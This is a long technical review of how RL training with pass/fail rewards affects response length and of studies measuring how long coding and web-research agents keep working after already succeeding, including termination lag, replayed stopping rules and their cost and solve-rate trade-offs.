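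The argument is also about the losses of whole responses, whereas a training update changes the probabilities of individual tokens. A lower loss for long failures suggests that PPO will lengthen responses but doesn't prove it. The experiments offer some support. When Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems that it always failed, the loss fell as its responses grew. On problems that it sometimes solved, responses became shorter as accuracy improved, under both PPO and GRPO. After PPO training on eight mathematics problems, the model's average response across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, although the reward included no penalty for length. Average accuracy changed little, from 57.0% to 58.4%, because a large gain on science questions offset slight falls on the three mathematics benchmarks.

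PPO could in principle treat work done after success differently than GRPO does. If the value network's prediction jumped to near 1 at the edit that fixed the SymPy bug and stayed there, the edit would get the credit and the forty steps of rechecking would get advantages close to zero. This would remove the reward for rechecking but not discourage it. The value network would also have to distinguish a correct patch from one that only looks correct, which is hard when the tests are hidden.

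### Why GSPO shortened responses

Algorithms in this family limit how far one update can move the model. For each token, they compute the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. If that ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update, they "clip" the token, meaning they ignore it. GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) instead computes one ratio for the whole response, so it keeps or clips all the tokens together.

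*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that GSPO makes the bias from sample averaging worse. In GRPO, correct and incorrect responses contribute about equally to each update, so the preference for short successes and the preference for long failures roughly offset each other. GSPO clips far more tokens than GRPO. The clipping limits are also commonly set wider for increases in probability than for decreases, so GSPO discards more incorrect responses than correct ones. The correct responses then dominate the update, and among them the loss favours the short ones. The paper proposes multiplying each response's loss by its length to correct this.

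The change in response length also depended on the training data, so the algorithm alone doesn't determine whether responses shorten or lengthen. Under GSPO, responses shortened when the model trained only on ViRL39K, a set of questions about images, but lengthened when the training data also included harder mathematics problems. Besides the pass/fail reward, the model in these runs could earn an extra 0.5 for following the required format and lose up to 0.3 for responses close to the length limit. Those terms were the same in the GRPO and GSPO runs, so they can't alone explain why response length moved in opposite directions.

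### Rollouts that hit the limit

The formula for the push assumes that every rollout ends on its own. In practice, some are cut off at the length limit, and Han and colleagues note that these almost always score 0. They are also the longest in their group, so they raise the average length of the failures and push training towards shorter responses.

One rollout that hits the token limit can outweigh the other seven in its group. In the earlier example, four correct rollouts of 1,200 tokens and four incorrect ones of 1,000 gave a push of +800. If one of the failures instead runs until the software cuts it off at 4,096 tokens, the failures average 1,774 tokens and the push becomes about −2,300. Training can therefore still shorten a model's rollouts when its successes are longer than its ordinary failures, provided that enough rollouts hit the limit.

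This applies only if truncated runs usually fail. If the software instead submits the unfinished edits, as SWE-agent's did, and those edits pass, the update reinforces a long run in which the agent never chose to submit.

Some training set-ups add a graded length penalty near the token limit. In the GSPO experiments on image questions, the limit was 4,096 tokens and the penalty started at 3,584, rising steadily to 0.3 at the limit. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, but one is long enough to be penalized. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the long rollout gets an advantage of about −2.65 whether it loses 0.3 or 0.01, and the others get about +0.38 each. This creates a strong training signal against length, but the signal is zero again if all eight rollouts finish below 3,584 tokens.

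### Length and accuracy can separate

Han and colleagues argue that GRPO doesn't reward length for its own sake, since it favors longer responses only if they really are correct more often. But the formula measures a correlation among the model's current samples. Correct rollouts may be longer because a method that works takes more steps to write out, and adding text to a response that has already used that method need not make it more likely to be correct.

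Nohara and colleagues trained models with the same set-up but different controls on length. Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with token averaging and no length penalty, wrote more than 12,000 tokens on average on the 2024 AIME and scored 19.5%. The best version with a length penalty averaged about 6,600 tokens and scored 24.7%. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate length for many combinations of model and benchmark, including code generation, but for Qwen3-1.7B the unpenalized model matched or slightly outperformed the best penalized one. Training on correctness alone can evidently leave a model writing well past the length at which it is most accurate.

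### Credit for work after the answer

When training adds tokens overall, the extra tokens could come before or after the model has found the answer. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined the two stretches separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and the right format. They then split each rollout's reasoning into sentences, tried to extract an answer after each one, and marked the first sentence at which the extracted answer was correct.

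As training went on, accuracy rose, and words associated with checking and verification became more common both before and after the marked sentence. The increase before it may well reflect useful checking, but the increase after it is a possible sign of over-insurance. In one example, a word problem about a morning walk, the model failed early in training to convert the final time into minutes. Midway through training, it gave the correct answer, 204. Late in training, it gave 204, added a verification passage and gave 204 again.

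Wei and colleagues also counted how often each rollout repeated its final answer. For the same problem, successful rollouts did so more often than failed ones, and the difference was already present, though slight, early in training. Their explanation is that the single advantage GRPO gives a successful rollout also reinforces the tokens after the answer, so an initial habit of repeating correct answers could grow. (Their remedy, which gives the method its name, edits successful rollouts to end sooner.)

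A shared advantage does not produce this growth by itself. Suppose a model has just reached the right answer and is equally likely to stop or do one more check. Of four rollouts that reach this point, two stop and two check, and all four pass with an advantage of +1. Each rollout that stopped raises the log-odds of stopping by 0.5 units, and each that checked lowers them by 0.5 units, so the total change is zero. If the model checks 80% of the time, each stop raises the log-odds by 0.8 units and each check lowers them by 0.2, but checks are four times as common, so the changes still cancel on average.

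The quick fix and the checked fix are in this position. The update reinforces both submitting early and rechecking, but the agent chooses between them at the same point, so they can't both become more likely. If the agent learned only from such pairs, its habit at that point would drift at random. Sample averaging would shift it towards the quick fix, because it gives each token of a shorter success more weight.

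Training favours more work after the answer only if that work correlates with higher advantages. Wei and colleagues state this condition and note that training does not necessarily reinforce every token after the answer. The condition can be met, for example, when the extra work includes checks that catch errors. Rollouts that skip the checks then fail more often, and the update rightly favours checking.

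A general habit of continuing could also meet the condition, even if the checks were useless. Suppose that in successful rollouts the model tends to restate its answer, while in failed ones it tends to state a wrong answer once and end. The positive advantage then reinforces continuing after a correct answer, and the negative advantage discourages ending after a wrong one. If the model can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, both changes make it more likely to continue after any answer.

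The evidence fits this second account but doesn't establish it. The observations about checking words come from one training run, and longer responses would contain more checking words even if the model's habits hadn't otherwise changed. Wei and colleagues didn't compare this run with one that used a different reward, so the run doesn't show that the pass/fail reward caused the increase.

### Longer failures and repetitive successes

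Fatemi and colleagues compared correct and incorrect responses from four models on three benchmarks, and the incorrect ones were longer on average in all twelve comparisons. This is the opposite of what one might expect if successful rollouts contain more unnecessary repetition. For one small reasoning model, correct responses on the MATH-500 benchmark averaged 3,518 tokens and incorrect ones 11,519. For Phi-4, which did not have that kind of reasoning training, the averages were 529 and 1,107.

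These averages pool different problems, which may be part of the explanation. Hard problems produce long responses and many errors, so incorrect responses would be longer overall even if length had nothing to do with correctness within each problem. GRPO compares rollouts only with others on the same problem, and Wei and colleagues do the same when they count repeated answers. The pooled averages are therefore not the two lengths that the formula requires.

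The two findings could also both hold for a single problem, because one concerns total length and the other concerns repetition. Suppose each correct rollout reaches the answer after 500 tokens, then restates and checks it for another 500, while each incorrect rollout searches for 1,200 tokens, states a wrong answer and ends. With four of each, the push is −800, so responses should get shorter overall as the long searches become rarer. The habit of carrying on after an answer could still strengthen at the same time, by the route described above. A developer who monitored only average length would then see an improvement and miss the growing over-insurance.

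The starting model may also matter. Wei and colleagues saw checking words increase in a base model with no earlier training in long reasoning. When they applied plain GRPO to three Qwen3 models that already reasoned at length, average thinking fell by 3.8%, 1.8% and 9.2%, and average accuracy also fell slightly. The formula predicts shorter thinking if those models' failures were longer than their successes on the same problems. Truncation could also have contributed, since training cut rollouts off at 28,000 tokens and the models already averaged about 14,000 to 21,500 tokens of thinking on the AIME problems before this training.

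Researchers could decide between these explanations by measuring the rollouts within each group. For every problem, they would record the total length of the correct and incorrect rollouts, how many hit the limit, and how many tokens each correct rollout produced before and after its first correct answer. If the correct rollouts were shorter in total but longer after an answer appeared, the two findings would be compatible. For a coding agent, the dividing point is the first correct patch, as Cim and colleagues define it.

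## Measuring how long agents work after they have succeeded

To measure how long an agent works after it has succeeded, researchers have to find when its result first became correct. They did this for written answers before they did it for agents. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) split the responses of two reasoning models into "solutions", stretches of text that each contain an explicit answer, and located the first correct one. When asked what 2 plus 3 is, QwQ-32B-Preview gave 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first was correct and took 39 tokens.

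Chen and colleagues defined "outcome efficiency" as the number of tokens up to the first correct answer divided by the number in the whole response. For the question about 2 plus 3, it was 39 / 901, or 4.3%. They averaged this over all the questions in a test set, counting a question as zero if the response never contained a correct answer. On elementary-school word problems, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 41.9%, although it answered 96.9% of them correctly. In more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution had it. The model also gave more solutions to easy competition problems than to hard ones (3.7 against 3.0 on average), so the extra solutions weren't concentrated on the problems where a mistake was most likely.

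A coding agent's answer is the state of a codebase, which changes whenever the agent edits a file. Finding the first correct state therefore requires saving and testing many versions of the codebase.

### Finding the first correct patch

Cim and colleagues use a logging program between the agent and the model to save the patch after every step, when the agent requests its next command. They test the saved patches after the run ends. Many steps only read files or run tests, which leaves the patch unchanged, and identical patches need testing only once. A run of fifty steps may therefore produce just a few patches to test.

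Let F be the first step whose patch passes the hidden tests, called the time to first correct patch, and let S be the step at which the agent stops. Then

termination lag = S − F

normalized termination lag = (S − F) / S

In the invented SymPy example of a checked fix, the agent makes the right edit at step 10 and submits at step 51. Its termination lag is 51 − 10 = 41 steps, and its normalized lag is 41 / 51, or 80%. In the quick fix, the agent submits at step 11, so its lag is 1 step, or 9% of the run. Submitting takes a step, so even an agent that stops at once has a lag of 1 step. Normalized lag also depends on how long the agent took to find the fix. If the agent in the checked fix had searched for 200 steps before the same 41 steps of rechecking, its normalized lag would be only 17%.

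Some runs don't fit the definitions neatly. Suppose an agent has a correct patch at step 10, breaks it at step 20, repairs it at step 35 and submits at step 40. Its lag is 30 steps, but its patch was broken for 15 of them. In the SymPy example, the run with the broken fix reaches a correct patch but ends with a wrong one. Cim and colleagues count such runs separately and report lags only for runs that end with a correct patch.

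### How long five models kept working

The study covers five models and three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 Python tasks, SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks that need longer runs. All five models ran in OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, and Qwen3-Coder also ran in mini-SWE-agent. Each model attempted each task once. The table gives medians for solved tasks.

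| Model and setting | First correct patch (step) | Termination lag (steps) | Share of run after first correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified, mini-SWE-agent | 22 | 12 | 37% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 34 | 18 | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 50 | 56 | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Verified | 9 | 10 | 54% |
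| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 9 | 6 | 36% |

GPT-6 Luna's figure for the first correct patch also includes runs that later broke the patch. The fifth model, Seed-OSS-36B, showed the same gap on SWE-bench Pro, but it solved few tasks.

The share of a run spent on work after the first correct patch doesn't show how many steps that work took. It was more than half of a typical successful run for both Claude Haiku 5.5 and Laguna-XS.2, but that meant 10 steps for Haiku and more than 50 for Laguna. Laguna had a budget of 250 steps and Qwen3-Coder had 100, but the smaller budget probably explains little of the difference between those two models, because only 1–4% of solved runs in any setting reached a step or context limit.

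Later steps also tend to cost more because the model's input keeps growing. The input grew by a median of 30% for Qwen3-Coder on Verified and 78% for Laguna between the first correct patch and the end of the run. As a rough illustration, suppose Laguna's input grows evenly from almost nothing until the first correct patch, and then evenly by another 78%. The last 60% of the steps would then process about 80% of the input tokens. Their share of the bill would be smaller, since providers usually charge less for cached input.

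### What the agents did in those steps

Cim and colleagues sorted the later steps of successful runs by activity, using rules based on the tool and its arguments. They also tracked what happened to the correct patch in every run that reached one. They give no such breakdown for Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Model and benchmark | Steps spent verifying | Steps spent exploring | Steps editing source code | Runs where patch stayed correct | Runs where patch broke, then recovered | Runs that ended with a broken patch |
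|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 63% | 21% | 2% | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 62% | 15% | 5% | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 59% | 29% | 4% | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 48% | 29% | 6% | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 55% | 22% | 5% | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Seed-OSS, Pro | 50% | 22% | 19% | 79% | 17% | 4% |

Verification means running existing tests, writing and running new ones, or building the project. Exploration includes reading files, searching the code, and reviewing changes with Git. Many programmers would count the Git reviews as checking, so the true share of checking may be higher than the 48–63% in the table.

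Few of these steps changed the source code, so most runs kept their correct patch. But Laguna broke a correct patch at least once in 39% of the Multilingual runs where it had reached one, even though only 6% of its later steps in successful runs were source edits. It repaired most of those patches before submitting.

Some runs lost a correct patch by continuing to work, which lowered the solve rate. Laguna solved 48.0% of the Multilingual tasks, and those were 92% of the runs that ever had a correct patch. If every run had stopped at its first correct patch, Laguna would have solved about 52% (48.0 / 0.92). The same calculation adds about two percentage points for Qwen3-Coder on Multilingual and less than half a point on Verified.

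Other researchers have also seen agents lose good code. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang et al., 2026) compared 16,758 runs with the maintainers' patches. In 60–69% of the failures under two of the three frameworks, the agent edited the right functions but produced a wrong patch. The most common pattern in that group was that the agent reached the right code and then overwrote it or kept reworking it. This doesn't measure how often agents broke a working patch, because code that resembles the maintainers' fix may never have passed the tests.

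### Tests repeated on unchanged code

Rerunning the same test without changing the patch is a more direct sign of idle checking. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, looked for this in 1,200 runs on 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and mini-SWE-agent with three models. They split each run at every new patch, grouped executions of the same tests within each segment, and counted all but the last execution in each group as repeats.

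Between 50% and 83% of tasks had at least one repeat, depending on the model and framework. Three of the four combinations averaged 2.1 to 2.5 repeats per task, and mini-SWE-agent with MiniMax-M3 averaged 5.3. Repeats accounted for at most 5.4% of the cost of a task. In the termination-lag study, by comparison, verification took up roughly a fifth of the steps in Qwen3-Coder's successful runs on Verified. The two studies used different models and units, but the gap suggests that exact repetition is only a small part of the checking agents do.

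Not every repeat was idle, either. Hu and colleagues found three common causes:

- The agent didn't know how to run the project's tests. On one Django task, Claude Code tried the wrong test command eight times before it found the project's own test runner, which then passed all 31 tests.
- The output was cut off or unclear. On a SymPy task, an agent ran one test eight times with different output filters, looking for the cause of two reported exceptions.
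- The agent was stuck. On another Django task, a single old test failed because it expected the behavior that the issue asked to remove. The agent recognized this but couldn't decide whether it was allowed to update the test. It ran one test suite 22 times and another test 18 times without changing the patch, until it ran out of steps.

In the first two causes, the agent couldn't use the test results, so running the tests again could supply new information. The third most resembles the idle checks described earlier, but that agent never succeeded at its task. Hu and colleagues count repeats over the whole run, so their figures include repeats during searching and debugging as well as any after success.

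### Removable calls in web research

Similar habits appear outside coding. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that an agent answers by searching the web, reading files and running code. In *CARE-PO*, which mainly proposes a training method, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 GAIA runs by two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model. Another language model marked a tool call as removable if it judged that the agent could have skipped the call or merged it with a neighbouring one. It marked 68.0% of all calls as removable, and 82.8% of the runs contained at least one.

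In one example, the larger model found the clinical trial it needed with its first search and fetched the page with its second call. It then made 13 more calls, including seven repeat searches for the same trial number, before giving the correct answer.

The 68% figure covers much more than rechecking, though. One of the judge's labels, "over-verification", is close to over-insurance: it means rechecking a fact when the agent already has enough information to finish. Ye and colleagues group it with irrelevant searches and with calls that split one request into several, and give no separate figure. Many removable calls also came from runs that went wrong. Among the runs with closely repeated calls, 68.1% gave a wrong answer. In later runs by the smaller model, 15.6% reached the 20-call limit, and almost all of those failed.

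The judge's reliability is also uncertain. In the later set it marked 61.0% of calls as removable, reasonably close to the original figure. It also agreed almost perfectly with a simple rule for spotting near-duplicate calls, but those are the easy cases. The judge had access to the reference answer and the whole run, so it may have marked searches as removable that were sensible given what the agent knew at the time.

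### What the agent couldn't know

The same problem affects termination lag, because only the hidden tests show when the patch became correct. Cim and colleagues found that among Qwen3-Coder's runs on Verified that ever reached a correct patch, the first source edit was already correct in 82%. But most of its runs never reached a correct patch, and the agent can't tell during a run which kind it is in, so this result doesn't show that it should simply submit its first edit.

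The published figures suggest that Qwen3-Coder would have solved about 36% of the tasks, instead of 43.8%, if it had always submitted its first edit. It reached a correct patch in about 44% of its runs, and the first edit was already correct in 82% of those. The same policy would have cut Laguna's solve rate on Multilingual from 48% to about 25%. Stopping at the first correct patch would eliminate the lag, but stopping at the first edit would lose many tasks that the agents went on to solve. Termination lag is therefore an upper limit on what a better stopping rule could save, and a real rule would save less.

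Agents also keep working long after a run has gone irretrievably wrong. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They marked the point in each run after which the agent never recovered. Half of the runs had passed that point by about step 12, but the median run lasted 27 steps. Only 18% of the runs ended soon after that point. In 28%, the agent mainly ran checks that could no longer change the outcome.

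Agents can keep working long after a run's result is settled, whether the run has succeeded or failed. This may partly reflect a general difficulty in judging how a run is going. Zhao and colleagues had a separate model read a run up to some point and say whether it was already lost. Even when given the task's requirements, the model identified only 28.8% of the runs that were already lost. Recognizing a finished success may be easier, but the experiment didn't test that.

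### When the hidden tests are wrong

Measuring termination lag depends on tests to identify the first correct patch, so faulty tests can make the measurement wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark). Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

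In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test file, for example, imports a function called get_annotation. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct patch fails unless it uses the same name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests also cover two others.

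Such tests can make the lag look too short. If an agent fixes the bug at step 10 but happens to satisfy the tests only at step 30, F is 30 and the measured lag leaves out 20 steps of work after the real fix. If the agent never satisfies the tests, the run counts as a failure and has no measured lag.

Weak tests have the opposite effect. Suppose they accept the half fix in the SymPy example at step 10, and the agent then notices the missing cases and finishes the job at step 25. Those 15 steps count as lag, although the agent needed them to repair the bug properly. The earlier finding that some wrong patches passed SWE-bench's tests shows that this can happen. OpenAI's audit gives little evidence of how often, because it covered tasks that a model tended to fail, while the lag figures come from tasks that agents solved.

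OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks, presumably from training data. A model that can reproduce a fix may reach F sooner, which would raise the share of the run that comes afterwards. Faults specific to Verified are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since Qwen3-Coder and Laguna had similar lags on Multilingual. Still, anyone using termination lag to compare agents should check a sample of the "first correct" patches by hand.

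### Prompts and other possible causes

An agent may keep testing because of instructions in its prompt. The mini-SWE-agent prompt, as noted earlier, includes an instruction to test edge cases before finishing. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) recommends replacing demands for certainty with explicit rules for checking and stopping. Its example is to run the relevant tests after the final edit and rerun them only after a relevant change or a failure.

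Cim and colleagues found nearly the same normalized lag for Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, which makes it less likely that one framework's prompt causes the lag. But they didn't rerun either framework without its testing instructions. Instructing agents to use tools economically doesn't seem to be enough to prevent redundant work. The prompt in the later GAIA runs included such an instruction, and the judge still marked 61% of the calls as removable.

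None of these measurements shows that a pass/fail reward causes the extra work. Ye and colleagues argue that the training objective is a more likely source than any one model's lack of ability, because 85.7% of the smaller model's runs and 80.2% of the larger one's contained removable calls. But both models belong to the Qwen3.5 family, so the extra calls could also come from training data or imitation examples that the two models share. The termination-lag study compares finished models that differ in many ways, and doesn't include two versions of the same model trained with different rewards.

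## Judging whether the extra work is waste or useful insurance

A long termination lag doesn't prove that the extra work was wasted. Work that finds nothing in one run, like the forty steps of rechecking in the SymPy example, can still be useful insurance over many runs. Judging whether it is requires comparing how many tasks the agent solves with and without the extra work over many runs, and weighing any difference against the amount of extra work.

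*Done, But Still Working*, by Yang and colleagues, makes this comparison on about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified tasks. It focuses mainly on Qwen3.6-27B, which ran in both mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent, a more elaborate setup with a dedicated file viewer and editor and a review step before submission.

### One recording, two endings

The researchers replay the commands from a recorded run in order, in a clean copy of the project, without calling the model. They save and test the intermediate patches, as Cim and colleagues did, and keep a running total of tokens, counting a cached input token as a tenth of an ordinary input token and an output token as four. For every command, they learn what the agent would have submitted if it had stopped there, whether it would have passed, and the token total so far.

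This is enough to test a stopping rule such as "submit when the tests first pass". Until the rule ends the run, the agent receives the same inputs with or without it, so the recording shows what would have happened. The rule may use only information the agent had at the time, and it must not change what the agent does before stopping. A new prompt or a fine-tuned model changes that behavior, so testing either needs fresh runs. The replay must also reproduce the original states. The final patch matched in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, although that doesn't verify every earlier patch.

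Comparing both endings on the same recording is much more precise than comparing separate runs. An agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in another, and this random variation can hide a small effect. On a shared recording, both endings share the same steps up to the stop, so the difference is exactly zero if the rule never applies or the patch never changes afterwards. On 178 tasks, the standard error of the change in solve rate was 0.40 percentage points for one such rule, compared with 2.68 for independent runs.

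Detecting a 2-point change with 80% power would take 56 tasks on shared recordings. Comparing two agents in separate runs would take 1,184 tasks, more than twice the number in SWE-bench Verified. The advantage of shared recordings was smaller in SWE-agent (1.28 against 2.58 points), where stopping early changed more results.

### What follows a passing self-test

In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B saw a self-test pass in 60% of its runs. It then ran 18 more commands, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs and 27% of the cost of all runs. The agent then submitted the patch it already had in 80–87% of cases.

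In SWE-agent, a self-test passed in 90% of the same model's runs, and 66% of their cost came afterwards, from 44 to 51 more commands. The patch stayed the same in only 55–58% of them.

When the patch stays the same, the extra work made no difference to that run's result, so the case for continuing depends on the runs where the patch changed. There was something left to fix, since hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where a self-test had passed. In 52% of 893 runs, the first passing self-test covered the file or module that held the hidden tests, but 28% of the patches from those runs failed the hidden tests. When the agent had run other tests from the repository, 40% of the patches failed them. Self-tests can be weaker on other tasks. In *FeatureArc* (2026), only 52.7% of the stages that ended on a passing self-test passed the hidden tests.

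However, more work would rescue only some of the 30% of runs that fail. In mini-SWE-agent, 25–34% of the runs with a passing self-test had a wrong patch at that point, but only 2–6% later reached a correct one. In SWE-agent, 7–9% did. An agent's own checks can help it fix only some errors, as in the earlier example of a misread issue.

### Two rules and what they cost

Yang and colleagues focus on two rules. The first-pass rule submits the patch as soon as a self-test passes. The two-pass rule submits the patch only after it passes a second self-test with no changes in between. The table compares each rule with letting the run finish.

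| Agent and tasks | First pass: cost saved | First pass: change in solve rate | Two passes: cost saved | Two passes: change in solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent, 78 tasks from seven new repositories | 27.3% | −1.3 points | 17.6% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent, 193 tasks | 59.9% | −5.4 points | 54.2% | −2.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent, 115 tasks | 19.0% | +1.7 points | 13.5% | +0.9 points |

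On another 115 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, the two-pass rule saved 23.1% and lost 1.7 points with Qwen3.6-27B, while the first-pass rule lost 3.9 points.

The researchers then made 386 new runs to replicate the two-pass result. They had specified in advance, in internal records, that the 95% confidence interval for the change in solve rate had to stay above −2 points. This is a non-inferiority test, a check on whether the data rule out a loss larger than a chosen margin. The rule saved 22.8% and lowered the solve rate by 1.0 point, but the interval extended below −2, so the test failed. The true loss may well be small, but the data don't rule out a loss large enough to matter to many users.

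An earlier analysis of the same runs had passed the test, with an estimated loss of zero. It recorded patches with a Git command that omits staged changes (edits already marked for the next commit), so some real patches looked empty. A partial correction moved the estimate by one point, as much as the effect being measured. Anyone repeating this kind of study should check how the software extracts patches before interpreting a difference of a point or two.

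The researchers also estimated how much an ideal stopper could save if it had access to the hidden tests, stopped only when a self-test passed, and never lost a solved task. It would save 25% in mini-SWE-agent and 57% in SWE-agent. The first-pass rule can save more than this because it gives up some solved tasks. The two-pass rule achieved 68–77% of the ideal saving for three models in mini-SWE-agent. In SWE-agent it achieved 95%, but its solve rate was 4.4 points below the ideal stopper's.

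A stopper that could end the run after any command would save 73–90%. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, the saving was 75%. Stopping successful runs as soon as the patch was right contributed 39 points, and immediately abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeeded contributed 36. Nearly half of this theoretical saving is therefore unrelated to working too long after success. No real agent has the information to make either decision this way.

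### Firing, change and repair

Whether a rule costs solved tasks depends on three quantities. Let r be the share of runs in which the rule fires, meaning that it stops the run. Let u be the share of those runs whose patch would have changed later. Let δ be the net repair per change: among the runs that would have changed, the share where later work turns a wrong patch into a right one, minus the share where it does the reverse. Then

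change in solve rate = −r × u × δ

The formula is exact for the recorded runs. If the rule doesn't fire, the two endings are identical. If it fires but the patch never changes afterward, both endings submit the same patch. Results can differ only in the remaining runs, which are a share r × u of the total, and δ is the average difference across those runs.

The next table applies the formula to 1,000 runs under the two-pass rule. The mini-SWE-agent column is approximate because its firing rate comes from one set of 460 runs, in which the rule fired 215 times.

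| Qwen3.6-27B, per 1,000 runs | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rule fires | 880 | 470 |
| Patch would have changed later | 352 (40% of those) | 47 (10% of those) |
| Net repairs lost by stopping | 28 (δ = 0.08) | 3 (δ = 0.07) |
| Change in solve rate | −2.8 points | −0.3 points |

A later change was about equally valuable in the two frameworks, but SWE-agent made them at four times the rate. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference in losses to this higher rate. SWE-agent's firing rate, nearly twice as high, also contributes. Its runs were longer too (about 90 steps against 50), and it ran the repository's tests 12–16 times per run instead of 4–9.

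The 0.3-point figure probably understates mini-SWE-agent's loss, because it includes the 712 runs that the researchers used to design the rules. Stopping after two passes raised the solve rate by 0.7 points on those runs and lowered it by about 1.3 points on the other 772, weighting each set by its number of runs. Those 772 runs cover the same 193 tasks as the SWE-agent runs, so it is fairer to compare SWE-agent's 2.8-point loss with the 1.3-point loss. δ was negative on the design tasks and positive on the rest, so it depends on the tasks as well as on the agent.

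DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a negative δ overall, and −0.18 for the two-pass rule. Its later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early preserved some correct patches. The 0.9-point gain from stopping implies that, if the runs had continued, the patch would have changed in about 50 of every 1,000, for a net loss of nine solved tasks.

A developer can measure the first two factors, r and u, on ordinary runs of a new agent because neither requires hidden tests. For the third, the researchers tried using δ from other agents. Their predictions were closer on average than those of simpler methods, but the difference was not significant. The predictions failed for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the δ taken from other agents had the wrong sign.

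A low r can also mean that the rule tests for the wrong signal. Qwen3-Coder mostly checked its fixes with its own scripts. It issued only 34 recognizable repository-test commands in 230 runs, and the two-pass rule never triggered. Yet Cim and colleagues measured a median lag of 12 steps for the same model in mini-SWE-agent, so the rule missed extra work that was there.

### Checks that change nothing, and changes that do harm

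Other experiments suggest that repeated checking often has little effect. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent review its own patches repeatedly on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Between 78% and 85% of the review passes left the code unchanged. The repeated-review procedure solved 184 tasks in about 189,000 steps, while a reference procedure with one attempt per task solved 189 in about 41,000.

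A check that could tell a fixed program from a broken one worked better. The agent ran each bug-reproducing test with and without the patch, and a test that passed both times earned no credit. A search built around this check solved 264 tasks in about 133,000 steps, while eight independent attempts per task solved 234 in 276,000. The search also tried different locations and kinds of repair, so the improvement can't be attributed to the check alone.

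*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of testing through the prompt. When told not to write new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking used 49.0% fewer input tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks out of 500. DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner used 32.9% fewer and solved nine fewer tasks. Neither loss was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals include losses of up to 6.4 and 5.8 percentage points, so this isn't evidence that the tests were useless. If the losses are real, the tests used roughly 12 million input tokens per additional solved task. The prompts also affected testing before the first correct patch, so the result is less specific to the work after that patch than a replay would be.

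More work can also destroy a good patch. Kim and colleagues found five failed runs in which the agent wrote a patch identical to the maintainers' and then overwrote it. All five patches passed when the researchers resubmitted them. Small models seem especially prone to this. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), which tested models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, forcing one pair of models to keep revising broke six more solutions than it fixed in the first round, seven more in the second and 22 more in the third. The pair still solved more problems overall if the software stopped revising each solution as soon as the code worked.

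A different safeguard lets the agent finish, then checks whether it changed its patch after passing a self-test and never saw its tests pass again. If so, the safeguard submits the last patch that passed. This saves no money, but it limits the damage from late edits. Yang and colleagues found that it raised the solve rate by 2.6 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and by at most 0.4 points for Qwen3.6-27B, whose late edits had done less damage.

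### The price of an additional solved task

When extra work does repair more than it breaks, the remaining question is whether the repairs are worth the money. The rule from the section on rewards can be rearranged for this. Waiting is worthwhile if

value of a solved task > extra cost per run / gain in solve rate

For example, if waiting for another pass uses 20,000 extra tokens per run and raises the solve rate by 2 percentage points, 50 runs use a million extra tokens to solve one more task.

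In SWE-agent, waiting for each further pass, up to the fourth, used between 0.8 and 8.4 million tokens per additional solved task. At an illustrative price of $1 per million uncached input tokens, that is $0.80 to $8.40, which most companies would pay for a working bug fix. In mini-SWE-agent, whether waiting was worthwhile depended on the tasks. On 178 of them, waiting for another pass changed the solve rate by at most 0.1 points, so stopping at the first pass was best at every value tested for a solved task. On another 115, stopping at the first pass lowered the solve rate by 3.0 points over four runs per task, so waiting was worthwhile if a solved task was valuable enough.

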